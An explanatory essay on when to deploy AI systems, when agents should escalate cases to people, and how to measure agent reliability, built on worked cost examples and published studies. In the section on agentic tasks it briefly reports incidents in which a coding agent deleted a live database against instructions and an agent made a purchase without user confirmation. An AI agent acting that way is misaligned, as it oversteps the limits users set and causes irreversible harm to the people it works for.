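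No study gives perfect information, so the 2024 paper calculates the value of a study of a given size, using the same trial and again starting from 500 patients. At the 2% threshold, perfect information was worth 0.00125 per decision, and a study of 1,000 more patients was worth 0.00101, about four fifths as much. Going beyond 4,000 patients added little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, more data had no value because no plausible result would have changed the decision.

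The estimated value of perfect information was two and a half times as high in the 2024 paper as in the 2022 paper, for the same kind of model at the same threshold. This is probably because the later calculation starts by treating every possible sensitivity and specificity as equally plausible, which strongly affects the result when only 43 of the 500 patients died. Such figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

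A hospital can test a model on fewer patients if it only needs to decide whether to use the model, rather than measure its calibration precisely. In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) planned a test in London of a model that predicts which patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. A study of 306 patients would have a 90% chance of identifying the best strategy at a 20% threshold. A 90% chance of measuring the calibration slope to the usual precision would require 1,181 patients. Increasing the study from 522 patients to 1,181 would add only 8.8% to its expected value for the decision, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend stopping at 522.

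They also point out that some hospitals won't adopt a model without a local study, however good it looks. A study is worth much more to those hospitals, because without it they would also forgo the model's expected benefit.

These calculations treat the target population as homogeneous. If the company pooled messages from all 20 clinics, it could measure the average net benefit very precisely and still install the system at clinics where it does harm. In principle, a company could use the same approach to calculate how much it would gain by learning p. Mikkelsen refused to do this for the hospital correction because there was no evidence about how p might be distributed, so the result would only have reflected an invented assumption.

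### When deployment is hard to undo

Cruz and Korthauer (2024), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca*, give the case for waiting. Replacing established practice too early can impose "potentially irrecoverable costs" on patients and hospitals, and a risk-averse decision-maker may want stronger evidence first. Cruz and Korthauer concede that waiting does harm if the new option is better, and they don't take a side. Their software draws decision curves that also show, at each threshold, the probability that each option is the best.

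The 2023 preprint *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* uses data from 2,403 women to compare ADNEX with a hypothetical standard test that has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 88%. At a threshold of 6%, ADNEX has a more than 99.9% probability of being the best option, so both someone who cares only about the expected result and a more cautious hospital would adopt it. At 41%, its net benefit is only 0.003 higher than the standard test's, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.019, and it has a 74% probability of being better. Someone who cares only about the expected result would still switch to ADNEX, but a cautious hospital that already had the standard test would keep it and collect more data.

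Despite the high probability at the 6% threshold, the decision to deploy ADNEX still depends on the hospital. At that threshold, ADNEX's gain over giving every woman the advanced operation is 0.014, before subtracting the costs of the ultrasound measurements and training. Whether the gain covers those costs will differ between a specialist centre and a small ward.

The two views are closer than they seem, because waiting also has an expected value. Suppose the message clinic receives 20,000 messages a year and can get the AI system only on a five-year contract that it cannot cancel. If it signs now, it can expect about 278 more true positives than with the receptionist across 100,000 messages. If it first compares the two methods on another 1,000 messages, it delays the system by less than three weeks and loses about three of those true positives. But the comparison might show that the receptionist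 is better, and the chance to avoid a five-year mistake adds about 31 true positives in expectation. The clinic should therefore wait, even if it cares only about the expected result.

If learning more would take a year, the clinic would lose about 56 true positives by waiting. Even perfect information would gain only about 56 over the remaining four years, and any realistic study would gain less, so the clinic should sign.

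If the clinic can cancel its contract at any time, it has no reason to wait. It can install the system today, keep comparing it with the receptionist, and switch back if she turns out to be better. That works only if she keeps sorting a sample of messages without seeing the system's flags and is still there to take over. A deployment that was easy to reverse in its first month may be hard to reverse after two years, once staff have left or lost the habit of doing the work. Some deployments can't be reversed at all. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies.

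The remaining disagreement is over whether harm caused by a change should count for more than equal harm caused by leaving things alone. Many doctors feel that it should. A hospital that agrees can set r below 1 or require, say, a 90% probability that the new option is better. It should choose the figure before it sees the results, and take into account that the delay harms patients who would have gained from the change.

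The company with 20 clinics can also limit its exposure by starting with three or four of them. A mistake then affects only those clinics, and their results improve the company's estimate of p for the rest. The company shouldn't simply start with the clinics that volunteer, since those may be the busiest, with the most urgent messages and the most to gain.

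## When the AI acts and when it passes a case to a person

A company can let an AI system act on some cases and escalate the others, which means passing them to a person. The system may then be worth deploying even where acting on every case would do harm, provided it escalates the right ones.

### The escalation threshold

Suppose a retailer uses an AI system to settle refund claims. Write p for the probability that the system's decision on a claim is right, E for the cost of a wrong decision, and R for the cost of having a person review the claim. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E. Escalating costs R, assuming for now that reviewers are always right. The system should therefore act when (1 − p) × E is no more than R, or:

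p ≥ 1 − R/E

If a review costs €5 and an error costs €100, the system should act only on claims it has at least a 95% chance of getting right.

This threshold works like the nurse's, except that the condition to detect is now "the system's decision is wrong" and the action is a review. Catching an error saves E − R and a needless review wastes R, so the exchange rate is R/(E − R), or 1/19, and the threshold t is R/E, or 5%. We can therefore calculate the net benefit of an escalation rule as we would for any other tool.

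*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits this way of weighing costs to Chow, who published it in 1970 in work on pattern recognition. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions. If c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, the system answers yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no when it is below c, and otherwise passes the case to a person. At the retailer, a person would see every claim whose chance of being valid is between 5% and 95%. The system doesn't need to estimate the probability exactly, as long as its estimate falls on the right side of each limit.

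The retailer can check its threshold using another of Chow's results. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a paper on quantum measurement, explains that the slope of the curve that plots errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. So the system should have been wrong about roughly five of the 100 escalated claims closest to the cut-off. If reviewers find 20 errors there, the system should escalate more claims, and if they find one, it should escalate fewer.

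Now take 1,000 claims. The system is right about 98% of the 700 simple ones and 80% of the 300 complicated ones.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System acts on every claim | 0 | 74 | €7,400 |
| People review every claim | 1,000 | 0 | €5,000 |
| People review the 300 complicated claims | 300 | 14 | €2,900 |

Without the system, people would handle every claim, at a cost of €5,000. Compared with that, the system loses the retailer €2,400 if it acts on every claim, but saves €2,100 if it escalates some of them to a person.

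The saving disappears if the system's probabilities are too high for the complicated claims or too low for the simple ones. If the system gives 96% for the complicated claims, it acts on all of them, the cost returns to €7,400, and the retailer would have been better off without it. If it instead gives 94% for the simple claims, people review everything, and the retailer gains nothing but loses only what it paid for the system.

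The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimates, as they nearly always are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. In the example, raising the single threshold to 97% would be enough, because it separates the claims rated 96% from those rated 98%. But the retailer could learn this only from claims whose correct outcome it knew.

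R is usually easier to estimate than E. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that moderate online content. It calculated the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly rate, and the cost of an error as the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so by the formula the model should act whenever it has at least a 36% chance of being right. That means acting on most posts, since the models were right 80% to 90% of the time on one of the two datasets. The cost of an error leaves out the harm to people who see a harmful post or have a lawful one removed, and including it could raise the threshold considerably.

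### What language models do when they can escalate

A language model working as an agent often makes this choice when no one has set a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured the thresholds that eight models seem to apply. Its four main datasets record human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. Each model received a case and the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. It predicted what the person had decided, then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case.

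DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. This ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models. According to the fitted line, those two would escalate most cases even if they were never wrong. A threshold of 53% suits a company where an error costs about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano's 91% suits one where an error costs 11 times as much. The models had no information about the cost of errors, so none of these thresholds is a mistake in itself. At the retailer, though, GPT-5-mini would probably act on most of the complicated claims.

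The threshold did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models had a higher threshold than the smaller (81% against 56%), while the larger of the two GPT-5 models had a lower one. A company that upgrades to a larger model from the same family could therefore change its escalation policy unintentionally.

The models also tended to overestimate their own accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju withheld the accuracy figure, they inferred the accuracy each model was assuming from how often it escalated. The assumed figure was too high in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, at 80% assumed and 78% actual, but on individual types of case the assumed figure ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. These estimates are indirect, and "accuracy" here means agreement with what people had decided,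 which for loans may not have been right.

They then told two of the models that an error is four times as bad as an escalation, which makes the correct threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
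| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even the best result leaves about one choice in eight wrong. Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to weigh errors against escalations was more effective. The trained model chose correctly almost 100% of the time, including on the film data, which it had not trained on, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy. Otherwise, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic with it. Its overall score then fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error counted as four times as bad as an escalation.

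The training therefore taught the model the formula but not how reliable its own answers were. The formula is one line of arithmetic, so a company could compute it with ordinary software and focus on measuring p on its own cases.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

People get cases wrong too. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold for a reviewer who is right with probability q. Escalating now costs R + (1 − q) × E, so the system should act when:

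p ≥ q − R/E

In Shaikh's paper the "reviewer" is a stronger AI model, but the algebra is the same for a person. If the retailer's reviewers are right about 97% of claims, the threshold falls from 95% to 92%. The best policy is still to escalate the complicated claims, which costs €3,800. But reviewing every claim now costs €8,000, including €3,000 from the reviewers' own errors. Letting the system act on every claim costs €7,400, so the overconfident system would no longer be worse than having no system. Assuming that reviewers are perfect can therefore lead a retailer to reject a system that would have cost less than human review.

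Claims that are hard for the system may also be hard for people. Shaikh's derivation treats q as the same for every case, but the decision to escalate should depend on how accurate reviewers are on the cases they would receive. If they are right about only 85% of the complicated claims, every three reviews cost €15 and save €15 in errors, so the retailer gains nothing by escalating those claims. Escalation could also bring no gain if reviewers see the system's decision first and mostly agree with it.

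Shaikh also considers when to escalate during a long task. Escalating early avoids the remaining work, which raises the threshold at the start, but waiting may show whether the work is going well. In a test with two small coding models, escalating partway through gave better results for the same cost than waiting for a complete answer before deciding.

### When reviewers are short of time

So far, each claim's threshold has depended only on that claim. When reviewers are limited, escalating one claim also takes review time away from others. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs to review, multiplied by the time each one needs, must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If 300 of the retailer's 1,000 daily claims are complicated and each takes six minutes to review, the retailer needs 30 hours of review a day. Four reviewers working six hours each can supply only 24,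 so either 60 claims go unreviewed or all 300 get less attention than they need. Hurried reviewers become more lenient and less reliable, which lowers q.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include this in the threshold by replacing R with the marginal cost of escalation, which is the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay it causes to other cases. If one more claim in the queue causes €10 of delay, escalating it costs €15 and the threshold drops to 85%. With €15 of delay it drops to 80%, and the complicated claims are no longer worth escalating. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best threshold falls as the queue grows. (They assume that the experts are always right.)

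In the model in *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a team that chooses which AI drafts to check does less checking at busy times, which may also be when there are the most errors to catch. In the paper's example, when risky drafts become more common, the team's queue lengthens, and the minimum risk of error at which a draft is worth checking rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Each choice is reasonable given the queue, but a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong now goes out unchecked.

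Errors that slip through can come back as extra work. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, plus a long repair in the 15% of cases where an error escapes, so the average is 51 minutes. But each long repair delays the tasks waiting behind it. When tasks arrive at half the rate the team could handle by hand, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only once the arrival rate passes about 76% of what the team could handle by hand. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why time saved per task is a poor measure of how the system affects waiting times.

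If the retailer doesn't have time to review every case above the threshold, it has to rank them. The riskiest cases are not always the most useful to review. One phone call may be enough to correctly settle a claim with a 10% chance of a €500 error, whereas reviewing a claim with a 40% chance of error is a waste of time if the receipt is missing and nobody can find out what happened. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends ranking cases by the chance of error, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, the impact and the cost of review. In its test, with time to review 20% of outputs, this ranking did about as well as one based on risk alone on exposure to wrong answers. It did better on a second measure, which depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can fix.

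Escalation also determines what the retailer can learn, because the retailer can check the system's accuracy only on claims that people review. Suppose the first few claims rated 90% all turn out to be correct, and the system then starts acting on such claims without review. If the early results were luck, the retailer won't find out. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having their system use a cautious lower estimate of its accuracy until people have reviewed enough claims.

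They compared this with a policy that treats the model's confidence as a true probability. To measure confidence, they had a model answer each question 20 times and counted how many answers agreed. Agreement was close to useless as a guide on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two small models was right only 79% of the time. Over 100,000 questions, the policy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method. The difference was much smaller on school mathematics problems, where agreement was a better guide.

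### When a check is worth its price

A system can often check something before it acts or escalates, for instance by looking up a record or asking the customer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI agents the medical rule of ordering a test only if its result could change the decision. In the paper's example, an agent has a customer's address that was stored 60 days ago. It can reasonably use the address unchecked to send some printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

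Some invented figures show where the limits come from. Say there is a 10% chance that the address is out of date, a check costs €2 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining to ship costs €20. With L for the loss if the parcel goes to the wrong address, the expected costs are:

Ship without checking: 0.10 × L

Check, and ship only if the address is confirmed: 2 + 0.18 × 20 + 0.01 × L

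Decline without checking: 20

Here 18% is the chance that the check reports a problem, and 1% is the chance that the address is wrong and the check misses it. Shipping without checking is cheapest if L is below about €62, and checking first is cheapest from there up to €1,440. Above €1,440 the agent should decline without checking, because the check isn't reliable enough for a parcel that valuable. If declining means passing the order to a person, the €20 is the cost of that person's time.

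For a parcel worth less than €40, the check would have no value even if it were free. The agent would ship even after a report of a problem, because there would still be only a 50% chance that the address is wrong.

Wang and colleagues built a system on this principle and tested it in a simulated environment with messages, contacts and settings. It spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, still approved every safe action, and let through no harmful action that it was able to judge. Harm still occurred in 7% of runs, mostly from planning errors that the checks weren't designed to catch. In a second environment, where they could use only part of the system, the saving was 21%. However, 7.9% of cases there ended in a harmful action that the system had approved, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks than under the fixed policy.

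The same reasoning applies to asking a person for help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines a missed-support error as acting alone when help would have materially improved the result. It proves that an agent can keep such errors below a chosen limit with the fewest requests by asking when the probability that help would improve its output is above a threshold. The agent's uncertainty alone is a poor substitute for this probability, since the person may not know the answer either. The method also asks for help in a small random share of the other cases, which is another way to learn about cases the agent would normally handle alone. On four tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, the method asked for help much less often than the model did when it decided for itself, and missed about as many or fewer cases where help would have been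 useful.

Checking every step is usually too expensive. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that having a model check each step of a coding agent's work multiplied its cost by 2.1 to 3.9. Occasional checks can recover their cost by shortening the work. In one calculation, checking about 15% of steps would break even only if the agent finished with 10% to 22% less work, and the largest reductions observed were 17% and 19%. These figures count only computing costs, so checking every step may still be worthwhile if an undetected error is expensive enough.

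People can't check cases selectively unless something distinguishes one case from another. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, people had to review 100% of the output of a tool that gave no sign of its confidence. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut this to 49%, and the error rate stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work as well cut the figure to 44%, but this took 2.3 times as long and the error rate exceeded the limit.

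### Certifying a rule before launch

A company can set its escalation rule without trusting the system's confidence if experts first judge a sample of the output. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a method for systems in which one model writes an answer and a second scores it. If the score is too low, the first model revises the answer. The escalation rule sets the score an answer needs for release and the number of attempts allowed. If no attempt reaches that score, the task goes to a person.

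Before launch, the company runs the system on pilot tasks, and experts judge the answers that each candidate rule would have released. For each rule, the method calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the company's limit, and it approves the rule only if that probability is very low. Among the approved rules, it picks the one that releases the most answers. If it approves none, people handle everything. The company also chooses a confidence level, say 90%, and the method guarantees with at least that probability that the chosen rule's error rate is within the limit.

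To show with 90% confidence that a single rule's error rate is below a limit of 5%, a company would need 45 correct answers in a row. A rule with a 5% error rate would achieve that just under 10% of the time (0.95 to the power of 45). Testing many rules makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so each rule has to meet a higher standard. Cho and Sun tested 30 rules, combining three scores with up to ten attempts. At the strictest stage of their procedure, a rule that allows all ten attempts needs 88 correct answers if it makes no errors, and more if it makes any.

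The researchers tested this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a 5% limit. After 1,000 evaluations, the system could answer an average of 2.5% of new questions without review. After 5,000, it could answer 24.2%, and about 1.2% of those answers were wrong. When the system instead released answers after several high scores in a row, without any expert evaluation, it automated 77% to 87% of questions at the two lower scores, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the answers were wrong. Instead of live experts, the study used the benchmark's answers, which the researchers corrected with the help of AI.

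A rule can also have an error rate below the limit and still not be approved, for lack of evidence. On 1,676 harder questions, one rule had an error rate of 1.5% in the calibration data, but 800 evaluations were never enough to approve it at the 5% limit. When Cho and Sun relaxed the limit to 10%, the method approved it in 22 of 30 attempts. They prove that no method can avoid this problem in general. If the gap between a rule's error rate and the limit halves, the number of evaluations required roughly quadruples.

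The evaluations are worth the expense only if enough tasks follow. At the retailer's prices, 5,000 evaluations would cost €25,000, and answering 24.2% of tasks without review would save about €920 per 1,000 tasks after the cost of errors. The company would need about 27,000 tasks to recover the €25,000, or fewer if the pilot used work that its experts had to do anyway.

The error limit applies to the average released answer, whereas the escalation threshold applies to each case. An error limit equal to R/E therefore prevents a loss but can leave no saving. Suppose the retailer sets the limit at 5%, its value of R/E, and automates as much as the limit allows. The system could settle all 700 simple claims and 140 of the complicated ones, with 42 errors in 840 decisions, exactly 5%. The errors would cost €4,200 and the remaining 160 reviews €800, for a total of €5,000, the same as having no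 system. The retailer should set a tighter limit or choose the approved rule with the lowest expected cost.

Cho and Sun's guarantee assumes that both models and the mix of tasks stay as they were in the pilot, so updating either model requires new evaluations. It also treats every error as equally bad and each task as separate, which is less realistic when one wrong action leads to others.

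## Why agentic tasks are hard to score with net benefit

Suppose the company with 20 clinics also uses an AI agent to buy the clinics' supplies. The agent reads stock records, compares suppliers, places orders and chases late deliveries. This task is agentic because the AI system chooses and carries out a series of actions, with no fixed list of outputs. Calculating net benefit requires five things that the clinic's inbox has and the purchasing job mostly lacks.

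| What net benefit needs | Sorting messages | Buying supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A case that can be counted | One message | An order, an offer considered, or a month's supplies |
| A yes-or-no condition | Urgent or not | An order can be partly right |
| One action | Open it now | Any mix of supplier, quantity, price and date |
| One value for each outcome | Roughly, a few lost minutes per false alarm | Anything from a late box of gloves to a large payment to a fraudster |
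| A truth that someone can observe | The nurse reads the message | Nobody knows whether a better offer existed |

### Where the assumptions fail

Net benefit is an average per case, so someone has to decide what a case is. If the agent looks at 40 offers of gloves and accepts one, the company could count one order or 40 decisions. With 40 decisions, an agent that picked the worst offer would have one false positive, one false negative and 38 true negatives, for an accuracy of 95%. True negatives add nothing to net benefit, but they do increase the number of cases it is divided by, so the same purchase would count for a fortieth as much. One of the two defaults, acting on every case, would also no longer be a realistic option, because it would mean buying gloves 40 times.

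Agents can also partly succeed at a task. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 professional tasks and reports both a pass rate and a graded score. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the tasks but scores 77.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 passes slightly more tasks than GPT-6 Astra (43.4% against 42.6%) but has a lower score (71.6% against 73.1%), so the choice between them depends on what a partly finished task is worth. An order that arrives with 38 of its 40 boxes is nearly as good as a complete one, but moving 95% of patient records to a new database and losing track of the rest may be worse than not moving any.

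The threshold t applies to a choice between taking one action and not taking it. The purchasing agent has many actions to choose from, so knowing there is a 10% chance of running out of gloves isn't enough to decide whether to order 30 boxes from one supplier or 50 from another. Each action also affects the next. If the agent buys six months of gloves today, it won't need to order any next month.

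A single exchange rate would give every failure the same weight, but agents' failures differ far more in severity than the clinic's false alarms do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, which takes seconds to correct. The other has twice deleted shared documents permanently and once overwrote a configuration file that engineers needed hours to rebuild. In real cases, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

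Often nobody can tell whether an agent did a task correctly, or they can't tell in time. Staff can see whether the gloves arrived, but a bug in an agent's code may stay hidden for a year. Even purpose-built tests have this problem. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

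The comparator can also be missing, because nobody would have done some of these tasks without the agent. Suppose the agent writes a weekly comparison of glove prices at 200 suppliers, which would take an employee ten hours. The report is worth whatever the clinics gain from better purchases, and somebody would have to measure that gain. The company can't count the ten hours as a saving, because it never thought the report was worth that much work.

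### When checking costs as much as doing

A nurse can read a message in a minute and tell whether it is urgent, but checking a long piece of work can take nearly as long as doing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls quickly, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. The paper notes that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. For longer tasks, it expects companies to deploy agents without checking the output, because each company keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. Using a second AI system to check the output may not solve this, since both systems can miss the same errors. These claims come from an economic model, and the paper does not measure how long reviews take.

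A simple calculation shows how much the cost of checking matters. Let w be the time a person needs to do the task, v the time to check the agent's work, and p the chance that the work is good. If the person redoes everything that fails the check, each task takes v + (1 − p) × w. That is less than w only when:

v < p × w

An engineer who needs four hours to write a code change and three hours to check an agent's version saves an average of 12 minutes per change if the agent is right 80% of the time. At 70%, she loses an average of 12 minutes. If good automated tests cut the check to half an hour, she saves an average of 2.7 hours at 80%. The calculation assumes that checks catch every error and that failed work is useless but harmless.

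The time each case takes also slows evaluation. To estimate net benefit, the company needs to know the truth about a sample of cases. At three hours each, 500 cases would take 1,500 hours, whereas the nurse could read 500 messages in little more than a day.

### The reliability an agent needs

One substitute for net benefit asks how often an agent must succeed to be worth using. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, compare an agent with a chat tool that helps a person do the same task. For each, they add up the cost of the user's time, the cost of interruptions and switching between programs, and the chance of failure multiplied by the average cost of a failure. The agent is preferable when its success rate is at least:

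R* = R_chat + K/C

Here R_chat is the success rate with the chat tool, C is the average loss from a failure, and K is the agent's extra burden in time and interruptions. K is negative if the agent saves time.

Suppose a clinic employee using a chat tool spends 30 minutes on an order and gets 95% of orders right. Supervising an agent that does the same work takes six minutes per order, which saves €16 at €40 an hour. If a failed order costs €200, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 95% − 16/200, or 87%. The break-even rate is 63% if a failure costs €50 and 94.2% if it costs €2,000.

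The formula still assumes that each task either succeeds or fails. It also uses the same average failure cost for both tools, although an agent can do more damage because it acts instead of only making suggestions. If the agent's failures cost €400 on average and the chat tool's cost €200, the agent's required success rate rises from 87% to 93.5%. The comparison also requires the chat tool to be a realistic alternative, which it isn't for the weekly price report.

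Alpay and Alpay add that a few very costly failures favour adopting agents earlier. By their own formula, this is true only when K is positive, meaning that the agent costs more to use and must fail less often to be worth adopting. For an agent that saves time, costlier failures raise the required success rate. Their cautious rule has the same limitation because it uses a low estimate of C. If a failed order could cost anywhere from €50 to €350, a company using the low estimate would accept an agent that is right 63% of the time. The high estimate is the cautious choice here, and it gives a required success rate of about 90% (95% − 16/350).

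### Estimating safe completion from process logs

A company can also use records of how its staff have done the work. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) analysed a multinational's log of 251,734 purchasing cases, with about 1.6 million events ranging from creating an order to paying the invoice. They built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. At each point, the agent takes the step that staff most often took in the same situation, but it hands the decision to a person if the situation has fewer than 50 precedents, the sums involved are too large, or past cases split too evenly between possible next steps.

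They measure that last condition by entropy. Two bits, for example, is the entropy of four equally common next steps. Raising the limit lets the agent make more decisions alone:

| Entropy limit | Cases with no wrong step by the agent | Human decisions per case | Cases with no wrong step and no human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 55.6% | 3.02 | 3.3% |
| 2.0 bits | 49.6% | 2.26 | 16.1% |
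| 2.25 bits | 45.2% | 1.90 | 23.1% |

Pal and Bhattacharya call the first percentage safe completion. These figures can support a decision much as net benefit does if each case that goes wrong is given a weight, measured in human decisions. Suppose that weight is ten. The 2-bit limit then has the lowest total of the three, at 2.26 + 0.504 × 10, or about 7.3 decisions per case. But the test cases contain only about 5.5 decisions on average, so having people make all of them would give a lower total. The agent is worth using only if the weight is less than about 6.6.

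These figures all assume that the staff's decisions were correct. The agent's step counts as correct if it matches what staff did next, so a better step would count as an error and copying a bad habit would count as a success. A wrong step also has no consequences in the test, because the record continues as the staff left it. The agent only looks up past frequencies, whereas a language model could read the invoice, so the 49.6% is a poor forecast of what a current AI agent would achieve.

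Small chances of error add up quickly over many steps. In the full log, with a limit of 2 bits, the agent could take 72.2% of steps without a person, but only 49.6% of cases would need no person at any step. At 1.5 bits, the figures are 53.3% and 7.1%. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes 20 steps without error only 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). To reach 99% over 20 steps, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

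Steps are rarely independent, though. If the same errors all fell in one tenth of tasks, and each step in those tasks was right 90% of the time, about 91% of all tasks would finish without error. In the purchasing log, multiplying the chances for each step predicted 40.4% safe completion at 2 bits, but the actual rate was 49.6%. The multiplication also ignores that an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. Even a correct probability of finishing without error doesn't measure how much harm the errors do.

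### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measure how an agent behaves apart from how often it succeeds. They take four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divide them into 12 metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar resources |
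| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (whether successes get higher confidence than failures), and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave each agent five rewordings of every task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

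Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably and recent models broke fewer rules, but agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every attempt. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, yet some did much worse when someone reworded the instructions. On GAIA, agents became no better at telling which tasks they would fail, so their confidence is a weak basis for deciding which work to pass to a person.

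Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study doesn't cover the models released since, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

The apparent size of the gains depends partly on the scale. The most accurate agent makes about a quarter as many errors as the least accurate one, and its reliability score is about half as far from 1 (0.85 against 0.69). The score also rewards some useless behaviour. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², so an agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores 0.36 and one that always fails scores 1. The least accurate agent in the study has an outcome consistency of 0.80,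 close to the most accurate agent's 0.85.

Measuring reliability can reveal problems that a success rate hides, but it is no substitute for measuring net benefit. Two agents with accuracies of 79% and 80% broke rules in 6% and 1% of tasks, respectively. Their violations had severity scores of 0.47 and 0.88, where 1 means no harm. A language model rates the severity of each violation, and the worst category counts four times as much as the mildest. These weights make permanently deleting a company's data as bad as four minor errors, which few companies would accept. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters.

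They also answer the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, but current models are far from that point. Until then, it matters whether an agent fails on different tasks each time or on the same identifiable ones, which a company can avoid giving it. It also matters whether someone checks the output before it is used. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful with that check but unacceptable without it.

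### Rising success rates

Success rates have risen fast on some measures. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

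This progress changes which projects are worth giving to an agent. By the rule v < p × w, a ten-hour project was worth giving to an agent with a 2.5% success rate only if the client could check the work in under 15 minutes. At 41.3%, the client can spend just over four hours checking. The index compares the agent's work with a professional's and records a yes-or-no result, but it doesn't measure what happens to the other 58.7% of projects. If the client spots the fault and hires a professional, the client loses the time spent checking. If the fault is in a building plan and nobody spots it, the harm could be enormous.

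Time horizons have the same gap. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the time horizon plot made by METR, an evaluation organisation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in the original plot, and the update found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

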